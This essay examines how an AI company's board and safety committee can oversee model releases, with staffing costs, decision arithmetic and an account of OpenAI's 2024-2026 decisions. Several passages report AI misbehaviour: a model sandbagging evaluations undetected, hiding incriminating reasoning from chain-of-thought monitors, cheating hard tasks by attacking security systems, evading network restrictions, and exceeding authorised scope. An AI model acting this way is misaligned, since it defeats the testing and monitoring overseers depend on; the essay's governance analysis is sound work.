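Keeping management off a committee protects its independence but may reduce what its members hear. *Death by committee?* (Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin, 2021) found that committees made up entirely of outside directors held 25% of all director meetings in 1996 and 45% by 2010. In their summary of the research, they distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. An executive who sits on a committee has a reason to share what he knows because he can vote, whereas one who attends only as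 a guest can influence the result by withholding information.

The data fit this explanation. As companies moved more work to such committees, outside directors' purchases of their own company's shares performed worse, which suggests that they knew less. A one-standard-deviation increase in the meeting-based measure went with a 0.72% worse market reaction when the company announced an acquisition. An increase as large as the one around the American reforms of 2002 went with a company value 2.49% lower on the meeting-based measure, but only 0.45% lower on a second measure based on committees' stated duties. The wide gap between these two estimates is a reason not to rely on either.

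Ravina and Sapienza, by contrast, found that members of audit committees traded better than other independent directors. Both results could be right if committee members learn a lot about their own subject while the rest of the board learns less.

When OpenAI removed management from its safety committee in 2024, the heads of preparedness and security presumably went from members to guests and may have become less forthcoming. Adams and colleagues are cautious about policy and suggest that regulators may have to accept somewhat lower company valuations in return for fewer corporate failures. That trade is easy to accept when a committee's purpose is to prevent catastrophes.

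The committee can recover some of the lost information by making reports compulsory, so that a guest can't choose to say nothing. It also needs to tell the full board what it has learned. Directors who must decide on a release after hearing only "the committee is satisfied" depend on the committee much as it depends on management.

### Three ways to give directors more help

Even a well-chosen director has little time for the job. Alces, in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, put it at about 17 hours a month, or roughly 200 hours a year, for directors of the largest multinationals. The figure is old, but boards' workload is unlikely to have fallen since. Shapira (2026), in *Board Overload*, argues that overloaded boards neglect long-term strategy and systemic risk. He wants regulators to consider removing some requirements for board involvement and to focus on how companies behave, letting companies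 decide who does the work. His argument is a good reason not to send every model update to the directors. *Closing the Information Gap* (2019) instead argues for giving directors independent staff, and asks whether anyone would hire a person to work under directors' present conditions and expect a good result.

In *Board 3.0*, Gilson and Gordon (2019) propose adding a few directors who do much more than the others. They describe today's outside directors as "thinly informed, under-resourced, and boundedly motivated". JPMorgan's revenue grew from $1.8 billion in 1976 to $99.6 billion in 2017, while its board shrank from about 24 directors to about a dozen. Simply enlarging the board again would make it harder to run, and adding committees would split it into groups that each know only part of the business.

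Board 3.0 proposes adding directors who are mid-career professionals. They would sit on a strategy review committee, with an office of analysts and money for outside consultants. Other directors would keep the compliance work. The idea comes from private equity firms, whose staff spend thousands of hours a year monitoring each company the firms own. The new directors would serve limited terms, to reduce the risk that management wins them over, and the company would pay them mainly in long-term stock.

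Gilson and Gordon's idea of giving directors analysts is the part worth copying for AI safety. Paying directors in stock makes sense if the aim is to improve a company's strategy, but it would give a safety director a personal stake in launching. Gilson and Gordon acknowledge the added expense of salaries and the friction when directors question management's plans. They also note that higher pay can weaken directors' independence when management helps choose them. The OpenAI Foundation could avoid this problem by setting the pay itself.

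*Captured Boards* (Nili and Kastiel, 2017) proposes giving the whole board its own office while leaving the directors as they are. This "board suite" would collect and distribute information independently of management, according to *Paper Explores Use of "Super Directors" to Improve Board Access to Information* (2017), a summary by MFDF, a group for mutual fund directors. The proposal is modeled on the "super director" whom activist hedge funds sometimes place on a board, who has the time and resources to do research for the other directors. A board suite would do similar work without the hedge fund's agenda.

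The main cost is staff, and management is the most likely to object, since it would have to answer a second set of questions. As cheaper alternatives, Nili and Kastiel suggest paying the lead independent director to spend more time on the company and letting directors serve longer. Longer service conflicts with Gilson and Gordon's term limits. A director in their tenth year knows the company better but has also had longer to become friends with its leaders. The case for long service is weaker at an AI company, because much of what a director learned about models three years ago is already out of date.

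The most radical proposal would let a company hire a firm as its board. *Boards-R-Us* (Henderson 2013), which describes joint work with Stephen Bainbridge, compares today's directors to lawyers barred from forming partnerships. A board service firm could employ full-time experts in every field a company needs and build a reputation that it would lose by approving bad decisions. Courts might also be more willing to enforce a firm's duties than an individual director's. Delaware would first have to repeal its rule that directors must be natural persons. In *Replacing the Board*, published by the University of Chicago Law School, Henderson claimed that nobody defends that rule.

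In *Board Governance for the Twenty-First Century*, Stevelman and Haan (2019) argue for keeping human directors who answer to their own conscience as well as to the law. People deliberating inside a board service firm would owe their loyalty to the firm, which creates a new conflict of interest. As employees, they also could not legally sit on the committees that listed companies must have. Stevelman and Haan also doubt that such a firm could afford enough talent if it cost no more than an ordinary board. Disney's whole board, for example, received about $3.5 million in a year.

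The antitrust objection to having a firm serve as a director is especially serious for AI. The rules against shared directors would discourage a firm from serving competitors, and the few frontier developers all compete with one another. A firm that had learned to oversee one of them could hardly sell that knowledge to another. There is no evidence yet that the arrangement would work, and a safety committee can already get the expertise it needs by hiring advisers while its own members keep the vote.

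### Directors elected by employees

Employees already know much of what a board's staff would have to find out. In Germany, they elect a third of the supervisory board at companies with 500 to 2,000 employees, and half at larger ones, where shareholders keep the deciding vote in a tie. This board appoints and monitors the executives but doesn't run the company. *Does good corporate governance include employee representation?* (Fauver and Fuerst, 2006) found that employee directors bring first-hand knowledge of operations and help monitor management. In *Worker Directors*, a survey of the research, Addison and Schnabel (2009) also saw promise for monitoring but thought the best share of seats was probably less than half.

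The traditional objection comes from the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, who warned in 1979 that workers with this much power would consume the company's assets and scare off investors. A change in German law let researchers test this. Stock corporations formed before 10 August 1994 had to keep a third of their board seats for employees, while most of those formed later did not. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compared the two groups and found no effect on wages. If anything, the companies with employee directors invested slightly more.

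A later review, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (2026), reports similar results from Finland and France, with some gains in productivity in Finland. Jäger and Schoefer think the effects are small partly because employee directors are nearly always a minority and many European workplaces already consult their staff. They warn against assuming the same results in the United States. None of these studies measured safety, so they show mainly that employee directors are unlikely to ruin a company.

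An employee director could have been very useful to OpenAI's board in 2023. Sutskever expected the staff not to feel strongly about Altman's dismissal, and a director they elected would probably have judged their feelings more accurately. An engineer uneasy about the June 2026 alert might also have been more willing to call a colleague on the board than a stranger.

But the same episode shows that staff who are loyal to the chief executive and waiting to sell their shares might elect a director who would defend him and the next launch. The chief executive could also damage the employee director's career. A safer version would let only the safety and security teams elect a representative, who would attend the safety committee without a vote. The company could not dismiss or demote the representative without the committee's consent. Managers of other teams would object that this gives one group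 special access to the board. They would be right, so the committee could also hear from them when they disagree with the safety teams.

### A safety committee with its own staff

When Kolter's role became part of OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. The table uses illustrative figures to show what that might involve for a five-member committee that reviews four major releases a year.

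| Item | People | Hours a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 600 | $0.4 million |
| Other members | 4 | 1,200 | $0.8 million |
| Head of staff | 1 | 1,800 | $1.0 million |
| Technical reviewers | 4 | 7,200 | $3.2 million |
| Incident investigator | 1 | 1,800 | $0.6 million |
| Lawyer | 1 | 1,800 | $0.5 million |
| Administrator | 1 | 1,800 | $0.2 million |
| Outside specialists, such as biologists | As needed | – | $3.0 million |
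| Computing for repeated tests | – | – | $2.0 million |
| Office, security and insurance | – | – | $0.8 million |
| **Total** | **13** | **16,200** | **$12.5 million** |

Each ordinary member would work 300 hours a year, about 50% more than the directors in Alces's figure. Four releases at 30 hours each would take 120 of those hours, and quarterly meetings another 60. Private meetings with staff might take 40 and changes to the safety framework 30, which leaves 50 for emergencies. Few sitting chief executives could commit that much time, so the committee would need more people like Kolter and fewer who run large companies.

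The four reviewers would spend about half their time on releases, or 900 hours on each release. That is enough to read the full results of 60 tests (five hours each), repeat six of those tests (60 hours each) and interview 20 testers (four hours each), leaving 160 hours to write up the findings and brief the directors. Directors would no longer have to rely on a random check to find a misleading result.

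But 900 hours is more than five weeks' work for four people. If the reviewers started only when the board paper arrived, a week before the vote, they could finish less than a fifth of the work. They therefore need access to test results as the company's staff produce them. Early access matters more than whether there are four reviewers or six.

The Foundation should employ these people, and the committee's chair should hire and dismiss them. Their pay is high to make up for the shares an AI company would offer them, since they shouldn't hold any. They should also agree not to work for OpenAI for a year or two after leaving, because a reviewer who hopes for a job there has a reason to go easy on the company. Some excellent candidates will refuse these terms. Employees borrowed from the company would cost less, but their careers would depend on the managers whose work they were reviewing.

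Management could fairly object that eight more people would know its secrets and that their questions would slow down its testers. The staff would also be biased toward finding problems, because a team that never finds one may seem unnecessary. That bias could offset management's, unless the directors simply adopted the staff's conclusions. To guard against that, the head of staff could give the directors the best cases for releasing the model and for waiting, and make no recommendation until they had discussed both.

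## Deciding whether to release or pause a model on incomplete evidence

Even a committee with its own reviewers will have to vote before anyone knows whether a model is safe. Some tests take longer than the schedule allows, and no test shows what millions of users will do with a model. Directors can make the decision easier by writing down, before the results arrive, which results would justify a release and who has to prove what. Then, after hearing from people who disagree with the recommendation, they choose a full release, a limited release, more testing or a halt, and record their reasons.

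### Criteria and the burden of proof

The committee has to set its release criteria before testing because, once the results are in, everybody knows which criteria the model would meet. Suppose the committee has agreed to hold any model that breaks into more than two of 20 test networks, and the new one breaks into three. An engineer then points out that the third network was running old software and shouldn't count. The engineer may be right, but nobody would have inspected that network if the model had failed to get in. Because the committee wrote its rule beforehand, it at least knows that excluding the network would be an exception.

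The criteria also have to limit how often staff may repeat a test. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck, it has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Staff often have good reasons to repeat a test, such as a software crash, so the criteria could allow repeats as long as the directors see every result.

If a model's risk is unacceptable, OpenAI delays it or adds safeguards until the risk falls, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*. But OpenAI's published framework apparently still lacked safeguards for the Critical level when Astra reached it, so whoever chose the safeguards knew which model they would apply to. The safeguards may still have been good, but outsiders had no earlier standard to compare them with.

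A pause also needs a criterion for ending it. When OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models in September 2026, it said that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). A director could check a condition such as no agent getting out of the rebuilt training environment in 1,000 attempts, but can't check somebody else's confidence.

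Who bears the burden of proof matters most when evidence is incomplete. On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of test results, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. By the next day it was pausing the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company had not shown that Astra was dangerous. If worried staff had first needed to prove the danger, that work might have continued for another 25 days, until OpenAI confirmed the finding.

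Altman and Brockman have since proposed a similar rule for the whole industry. According to InfoCom, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate each time its models were about to pass a set level of capability. The two would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next words of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their scores and that perplexity misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published. A committee could still adopt the rule and measure capability another way.

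Nobody can prove that a model is completely safe, so a committee that demanded proof would never release anything. A committee therefore has to decide how much doubt it will accept.

### A release decision in numbers

Suppose delaying a model does 1 unit of harm and releasing an unsafe one does 100. If p is the chance that the model is unsafe, releasing it does 100p units of harm on average, while delaying it does 1. The directors should therefore delay the model whenever p is above 1%.

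The directors believe that 5% of models like this one are unsafe, or 50 in every 1,000. Management says "safe" for 98% of the safe models and 60% of the unsafe ones, which comes to 931 safe models and 30 unsafe ones. So if management says that this model is safe, the chance that it is unsafe is 30 in 961, or 3.1%. That is lower than 5%, but the directors should still hold the model.

If 50 of every 1,000 models are unsafe, and an outside evaluator passes 98% of safe models but only 10% of unsafe ones, the evaluator would pass 931 safe models and five unsafe ones. A model that passes therefore has about a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, and the directors should release it.

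In this example, management's report doesn't affect the decision, because the directors would hold the model whether management said "safe", said "unsafe" or said nothing. Each hold counts as a loss of 1. If the directors follow the evaluator instead, the average loss is 0.56, because out of 1,000 models, the five unsafe releases add up to a loss of 500 and the 64 holds to a loss of 64. If the evaluation delays the launch, it is worth waiting for as long as the loss from the delay is less than 0.44. That is about 13 days if a hold would last 30 days and the loss grows evenly with time.

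All of these inputs are guesses. The table changes them one at a time.

| Change to the example | Highest acceptable risk | After management says "safe" | After the evaluator's pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 3.1%, hold | 0.5%, release |
| 10% of models are unsafe, not 5% | 1% | 6.4%, hold | 1.1%, hold |
| 1.5% of models are unsafe | 1% | 0.9%, release | 0.2%, release |
| The evaluator passes 25% of unsafe models | 1% | 3.1%, hold | 1.3%, hold |
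| Staff may repeat the evaluator's test up to five times and keep the best result | 1% | 3.1%, hold | 2.1%, hold |
| An unsafe release costs 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.1%, hold | 0.5%, hold |
| An unsafe release costs 30 | 3.3% | 3.1%, release | 0.5%, release |

If the other numbers stay the same, the evaluator's pass justifies a release as long as no more than about 9% of models are unsafe to begin with, or the evaluator misses no more than about 19% of unsafe models. Management's word is enough only if fewer than 1.6% of models are unsafe, or if an unsafe release is less than 32 times as bad as a delay. Directors only need to know these numbers well enough to tell whether their doubts about them are large enough to reverse the decision.

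Directors can improve some of the guesses. The company can forecast what a delay would cost, though management has a reason to forecast high. The evaluator's miss rate is harder to estimate, because so few models have turned out to be catastrophically unsafe. Directors could test this by giving the evaluator models with deliberately planted flaws and counting how many it finds. The starting figure of 5% has the weakest basis, since it only reflects what the directors believe before seeing any results.

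Evaluators with restricted access may miss more than 10% of unsafe models. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the terms for Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside assessors. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people. If the restrictions doubled the miss rate to 20%, the chance that a model that passed is unsafe would be just over 1%, and the directors should hold the release.

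The example also assumes that a hold prevents all of the expected harm. It may prevent less, because the repair could fail or a competitor could release something equally dangerous in the meantime. If a hold prevents only half of the expected harm, the highest acceptable risk rises from 1% to 2%. Management will often argue that a competitor is about to launch anyway, and the directors can quantify that argument. To justify a release at a 3.1% risk, management would have to show that about two-thirds of the harm would happen even if the company waited.

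### Limited releases

A company can also release a model to a small group first. If this costs 0.3 in lost revenue and cuts the harm from an unsafe model from 100 to 10, a limited release is the best choice when the chance that the model is unsafe is between 0.33% and 7%. That range includes both the 3.1% chance that remains after management's report and the 0.5% chance that remains after the evaluator passes the model. If a limited release only halves the harm, the range narrows to between 0.6% and 1.4%. Both estimates then fall outside it, so the directors should hold the model at 3.1% and release it fully at 0.5%, as before.

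A limited release protects against some dangers more than others. OpenAI released Astra broadly in September 2026 but at first kept its most advanced cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said the model could cause severe harm if criminals used it or if it took unauthorised actions by itself. Vetting users helps a lot against criminals but much less against unauthorised actions, because a model can exceed its instructions while working for an honest user.

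OpenAI noted that the second danger also exists inside the company. Halting a release therefore doesn't address it unless directors also restrict how employees use the model. When directors vote to "hold" a model, they should specify which uses must stop and who may still run it to repair it.

### Data monitoring committees in clinical trials

Medicine has long used part-time outsiders to make this kind of judgment. In many large drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug, and the company's trial team doesn't see the results by group until the end. A data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians sees them during the trial. A statistician independent of the trial team prepares the figures and presents them to the committee without the company present. The committee then recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial.

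The committee usually works with stopping limits that the trial's designers set before the first patient joined. Without them, repeated checks of the data would make a false finding more likely. If a drug does nothing and the committee checks five times, each time accepting any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, it has a 14% chance of wrongly concluding that the drug helps or harms patients. One common design with five checks therefore allows stopping at the first check only for a result so strong that chance would produce it about five times in a million trials. The limit relaxes to about 4% at the last check. Committees often accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than for success.

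In 1989 such a committee recommended stopping two drugs in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Doctors were widely prescribing the drugs to heart patients because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, and the doctors had good reasons to expect them to save lives. Only the comparison with a placebo showed that the doctors were wrong. By the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

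An AI company's board could copy the closed session, the written limits and the independent statistician from drug trials. The statistician's equivalent would be the committee's own head of staff. But a trial can compare deaths in the drug and placebo groups, while a safety committee has only one model and is trying to prevent an event that has never happened. Developers also keep changing a model, whereas a drug stays the same throughout its trial.

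Unlike drugs, AI models can also behave differently when they are being tested. OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing. Staff were pushing it to evade the monitors, so this doesn't show that Astra deliberately underperforms unprompted. But a committee that relies on preset limits has to ask whether the measured result reflects what the model can do.

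A drug trial's data monitoring committee normally only advises, and a separate regulator decides whether anyone may sell the drug. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, but usually no regulator then makes a second decision. The medical approach therefore fits the decision to continue a training run better than the decision to launch.

### Safety cases and dissent

Without a comparison group, directors need an argument that connects the test results to the claim that the model is safe, and a safety case provides one. OpenAI acknowledges that making safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings unplanned complexity.

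Apollo's work at OpenAI shows what a safety case might contain. thezvi reports that Apollo will assess four claims: that training gave models no incentive to secretly work against their developers, that demanding tests don't provoke them to do so, that they haven't tried it during internal use, and that staff could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. A director without technical training can ask what supports each claim and what would happen if it were false.

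The strength of a safety case depends on how its claims fit together. Suppose it has four claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true. If the case needs all four, it has only an 81% chance of holding. But if the fourth claim is that any trouble would be detected, it matters only when one of the first three is false, and the chance of undetected trouble is 0.7%. If detection becomes less reliable and the fourth claim's chance of being true falls to 70%, the chance of undetected trouble rises to 4.3%, even if the other three claims are unchanged.

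This is close to what happened with Astra. OpenAI's staff monitor a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. They found that Astra could control this reasoning better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The company disclosed this at launch and said that Astra had broken safety restrictions less often overall in its tests. A director would have wanted to know whether the case for release would hold if the monitoring failed.

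Tomek Korbak was one of the people best placed to answer, having worked on why models like Astra had become harder to monitor. He was among the three safety researchers OpenAI later dismissed. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that developers relying on monitoring for safety should not make their models still harder to monitor. OpenAI agreed that preserving monitoring needs a commitment from the whole industry, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The directors can judge the argument about monitoring without settling the dispute over the dismissals, but hearing it before Astra's release would have been more useful than reading it in a letter a month later.

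Safety cases have failed when nobody wanted to hear dissent. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had treated it as a formality because they assumed the aircraft was safe. This is a good reason for the committee's own head of staff to present the best case against release as well as the case for it.

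Directors should also write down their own estimates before discussing them, because the first confident speaker tends to sway the others. Suppose five members put the chance that a model is unsafe at 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.8%, 2% and 6%. If the highest acceptable risk is 1%, a majority would vote to release. But the average is 1.9%, so if the five are equally credible, the committee should hold the model back. A majority vote doesn't reflect how worried the minority is, which matters a lot when one outcome is 100 times worse than the other. The drawback of averaging is that one alarmed director could block any release by writing down 50%. The committee should therefore ask the members with the highest and lowest figures to explain them, and look for a test that would bring their estimates closer together.

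### Who decided at OpenAI between 2024 and 2026

OpenAI has made several decisions of this kind in public, but it has rarely said what its directors did. The earliest concerned o1, a model trained to reason before answering. In September 2024, OpenAI wrote that the Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the criteria for judging whether o1 was fit to launch and the results of its safety tests. The full board also reviewed the safety assessment. OpenAI didn't date the committee's review, so Altman may still have been a member at the time. It also didn't say whether the committee set the criteria or could have changed them, or whether the committee or the board approved the launch.

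In November 2025 a reporter asked Kolter whether the committee had ever had to halt a release or require changes to one. SecurityWeek's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that he declined to say, citing the confidentiality of the committee's proceedings. He did say that the committee could "request delays", which understates its power to halt a release.

Kolter later testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay. This is the best public evidence that the committee has influenced a launch, but it doesn't establish that the committee has ever blocked a release that management still wanted. Management may have agreed at once, or the committee may have had to insist.

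Management ran the company's review after the Hugging Face breach with outside advisers, and the committee oversaw it, according to the spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026). The more important decision came earlier, when staff let testing continue after the alert in June. In a letter to Altman, Senator Josh Hawley called OpenAI's decision to continue testing despite signs of rogue behaviour "reckless", according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Stopping one test for a few days does far less harm than delaying a launch. If that harm is 0.1 in the units of the example, staff should stop the test whenever the chance of a disaster with a harm of 100 is above 0.1%.

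Management also appears to have decided on the training pauses of August 2026. OpenAI's announcements on 7 August and 1 September described everything as the company's own work and mentioned neither the committee nor the board. That doesn't prove the directors had no part, since companies often leave such details out. But the first pause followed the test results so quickly that part-time directors could hardly have studied them. OpenAI promised safety drills and a fast-track process for emergencies in the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023. Directors could join a drill once or twice a year, so that they and the staff know in advance who may order a pause and when the committee must be told.

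A committee is better suited to deciding on a restart, because the danger has stopped and its members have time to read. On 28 August OpenAI restarted its largest training run after putting new safety and security requirements in place, including better isolation and network controls. It didn't say whether anyone outside management had checked them. On 20 September a model in training got around its network restrictions. The model may have belonged to a different run, but the new controls were meant to prevent this kind of failure. A committee that had to approve the restart could have asked an outsider to try to break the controls first.

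OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September is the best-documented case. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, explained the Critical finding to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In *Path to Astra* the company wrote that it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" under its framework, and again didn't mention the committee. Under the framework the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, so management presumably made this one, perhaps after the committee reviewed it.

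OpenAI published substantial evidence. In tests with prompts designed to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks in a simulation, where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

A result of zero failures is less reassuring than it looks. If OpenAI had run 100 such tests, a model that misbehaves 3% of the time would still have had about a 5% chance of showing none. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The directors needed that caveat before the release, and they may well have had it.

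On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was holding back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it told users about its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off in which a model less inclined to give up on a difficult task may also be more inclined to exceed its instructions. Beaumont reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns.

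Staff gave the warning about GPT-6.1 Astra, and management publicly explained why the model was held back. This suggests that OpenAI's management will sometimes stop a model itself, so the 60% in the example may be too harsh. It doesn't show a board overruling anyone. It is also a single case, and a release would have been unusually awkward that week, with training already paused and the industry's leaders due to meet President Trump the next day. California's attorney general, by contrast, accuses OpenAI in his lawsuit of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

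| Decision | Who acted, by OpenAI's account | Known role of the Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of o1, September 2024 | Not stated | Reviewed the criteria and test results |
| Review of the Hugging Face breach, from July 2026 | The company, with outside advisers | Oversaw the review |
| Pauses in Astra work and training, August 2026 | The company | Unknown |
| Restart of the largest training run, 28 August 2026 | The company | Unknown |
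| Release of GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | The company | Unknown |
| 11-day stop to training and evaluation, September 2026 | The company | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back, 28 September 2026 | The company, after researchers raised concerns | Unknown |

These gaps remain, because OpenAI wrote in November 2026 only that the results of its safety reviews "may be reviewed".

The closest comparison at Anthropic is its six-week delay in pretraining new frontier models. According to InfoCom, Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any safety incidents. It isn't clear from that account whether the board or management decided, so the delay can't be counted as an example of outside directors stopping a training run.

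### Recording the reasons

A good record would have answered most of these questions. For each decision, the minutes should identify the exact version of the model, the criteria and when the committee set them, the results, and the options that management rejected. They should include each director's first estimate and any dissent in the dissenter's own words. They should name the person or body that made the decision and the findings that would reopen it. If the committee releases a model because it estimates the chance of serious harm at 0.5%, it can later compare that estimate with what happened. One launch without a disaster proves very little, but a committee that keeps finding flaws it had considered unlikely should start with a higher estimate of the risk next time.

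Kolter has a fair reason to keep the discussions private, since directors and staff will speak less freely if they expect to read their words in the news. That reason does not apply to the outcome of a review. Data monitoring committees also deliberate in private, but the public learns when a large trial stops early. OpenAI could add two lines to each system card, giving the date the committee reviewed the model and whether it approved the release, asked for changes or made no decision.

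Publishing every request for a delay might make directors reluctant to ask for one, because each request would make the news and annoy management. The committee could instead publish yearly totals of the releases it reviewed, delayed and refused. When Christiano joined the committee, he wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". These totals would let people begin to judge the committee in the same way.

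## Making a board's refusal hold

A committee can refuse a release and record good reasons, and the company may still release the model. Management may read the decision narrowly, staff may threaten to leave, investors may withhold money or computing power, and the company's owners may replace the directors. Directors can prepare for all of this, but they have to start long before the vote.

Suppose a committee holds back a model until it passes another cybersecurity test. Management could release a smaller model derived from it, describe the launch as a research preview, or let a business partner offer the model to its own customers. If the decision is vaguely worded, management might believe in good faith that it permits any of these. The written record should cover later versions, derived models and partners' products. It should also name the employee who will switch off access and set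 a deadline for them to confirm they have done it. An internal auditor could check the logs two days later.

Partners need particular attention, because Microsoft once released a version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's internal panel had reviewed it. According to KTVU, Altman testified in May 2026 that Microsoft may sell OpenAI's technology only to the extent that OpenAI does, and that it gets nothing OpenAI withholds for safety reasons. The committee should check this testimony against the contract.

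### Staff, investors and owners

OpenAI's directors had no second candidate ready in 2023 when their interim chief executive changed sides. A board can avoid searching in secret by naming an emergency successor every year, as many companies do in case the chief executive dies or falls ill. Each year, the directors should ask that person privately whether they would also serve after a dismissal, so that the question doesn't reveal a plan. The board also needs a candidate from outside the company, because the chief executive usually trains the internal candidates, who may be loyal to them.

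Staff are less likely to resign over a delayed model than over a dismissed chief executive, but they will want to know the reason and whether the delay affects their shares. Lawyers can clear most of a public explanation before the vote, leaving blanks for the model and the test result. The explanation might say that outside testers got the model to break into a protected network in three of ten attempts, that the committee will decide again by 1 March, and that the planned share sale will go ahead. The company can make that promise about the sale only if its agreement with the buyers doesn't depend on the launch.

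Investors can make a refusal expensive just by attaching a deadline to their money. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, including money from partners, but the amount could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't complete its restructuring that year. A similar deadline for releasing a model would distort a safety vote. Directors who would normally accept at most a 1% chance that a model is unsafe would accept up to 5% if missing the deadline made delay five times as costly. They would then release a model with a 3.1% chance of being unsafe, which they would otherwise have held back.

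The board can turn down money that depends on a release date and keep enough cash to get through a long delay. A company that loses $1 billion a month needs $6 billion to wait six months. The company can also buy computing power from several suppliers under long contracts, so that no single supplier can stop its work. These terms cost money, because investors who give up control will want a lower share price.

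A company can protect directors from its owners by giving them fixed terms and allowing their removal only for misconduct or neglect. Delaware law already limits removal in this way by default for boards that elect only some of their members each year. If a third of the seats come up at each annual meeting, a founder with most of the votes normally needs two meetings to replace a majority. The founder may be able to do it sooner by enlarging the board and filling the new seats, unless the charter prevents it.

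OpenAI's investors would find it hard to gain control by changing the rules. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the for-profit company needs the Foundation's written approval to create new shares with voting rights on directors or to amend its governance guidelines. But the Foundation's board can still change the membership of its own safety committee, so fixed terms would be most useful for that committee's members. Fixed terms would also protect a member who had stopped reading the committee's papers, which is a good reason to limit them to two or three years.

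### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, tried to secure its independence after its founders had sold it to Google in 2014. At the time of the sale, Google promised an ethics board to oversee the use of the technology, but outsiders never learned exactly who sat on the board or what it could do. The founders later wanted stronger legal protection. Their ideas included a partial spin-out from Google (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*) and the legal structure of a nonprofit. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build.

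DeepMind's leaders were already telling staff about a plan to separate from Google in 2017, and in late April 2021 they told staff that the talks were over. The Verge Today's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* recounts that Google had put so much money into DeepMind that nonprofit status made no sense to it. The laboratory had lost £477 million in 2019 alone. Google's position was reasonable for an owner, and DeepMind had little to bargain with, since Google already owned it and was covering its losses.

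Google instead gave oversight of DeepMind's future work to its Advanced Technology Review Council, made up mostly of senior Google executives. DeepMind said at the time that it had "operational autonomy" and Alphabet's full support. But that autonomy had no legal basis, so it depended on Alphabet's goodwill.

In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, stepped down as its chief executive and became its chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the unit, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Engineers quoted in Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) worry that the barrier between DeepMind and Google is breaking down. Google disputes this and says that DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. Nothing suggests that the leadership change was related to a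 safety decision, but if one came up, DeepMind's leaders would have no independent legal structure to rely on.

The attorneys general got better terms from OpenAI in 2025 because OpenAI wanted their agreement before it restructured. Directors should likewise ask for powers while someone still needs their approval, for example before a sale or a funding round. The next company to face this choice may be Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that Google's former chief scientist, Jeff Dean, is starting with several colleagues. Dean has said it might make decisions that don't serve its purely financial interests. Google will be an investor and its cloud provider, so Dean would do well to settle now what happens if Google objects to one of those decisions.

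Google's outside ethics council had even less protection than DeepMind. In March 2019 Google named eight outsiders to advise it on questions such as facial recognition. They would meet four times a year and could not stop a product. More than 2,000 employees demanded the removal of one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it, before it had met.

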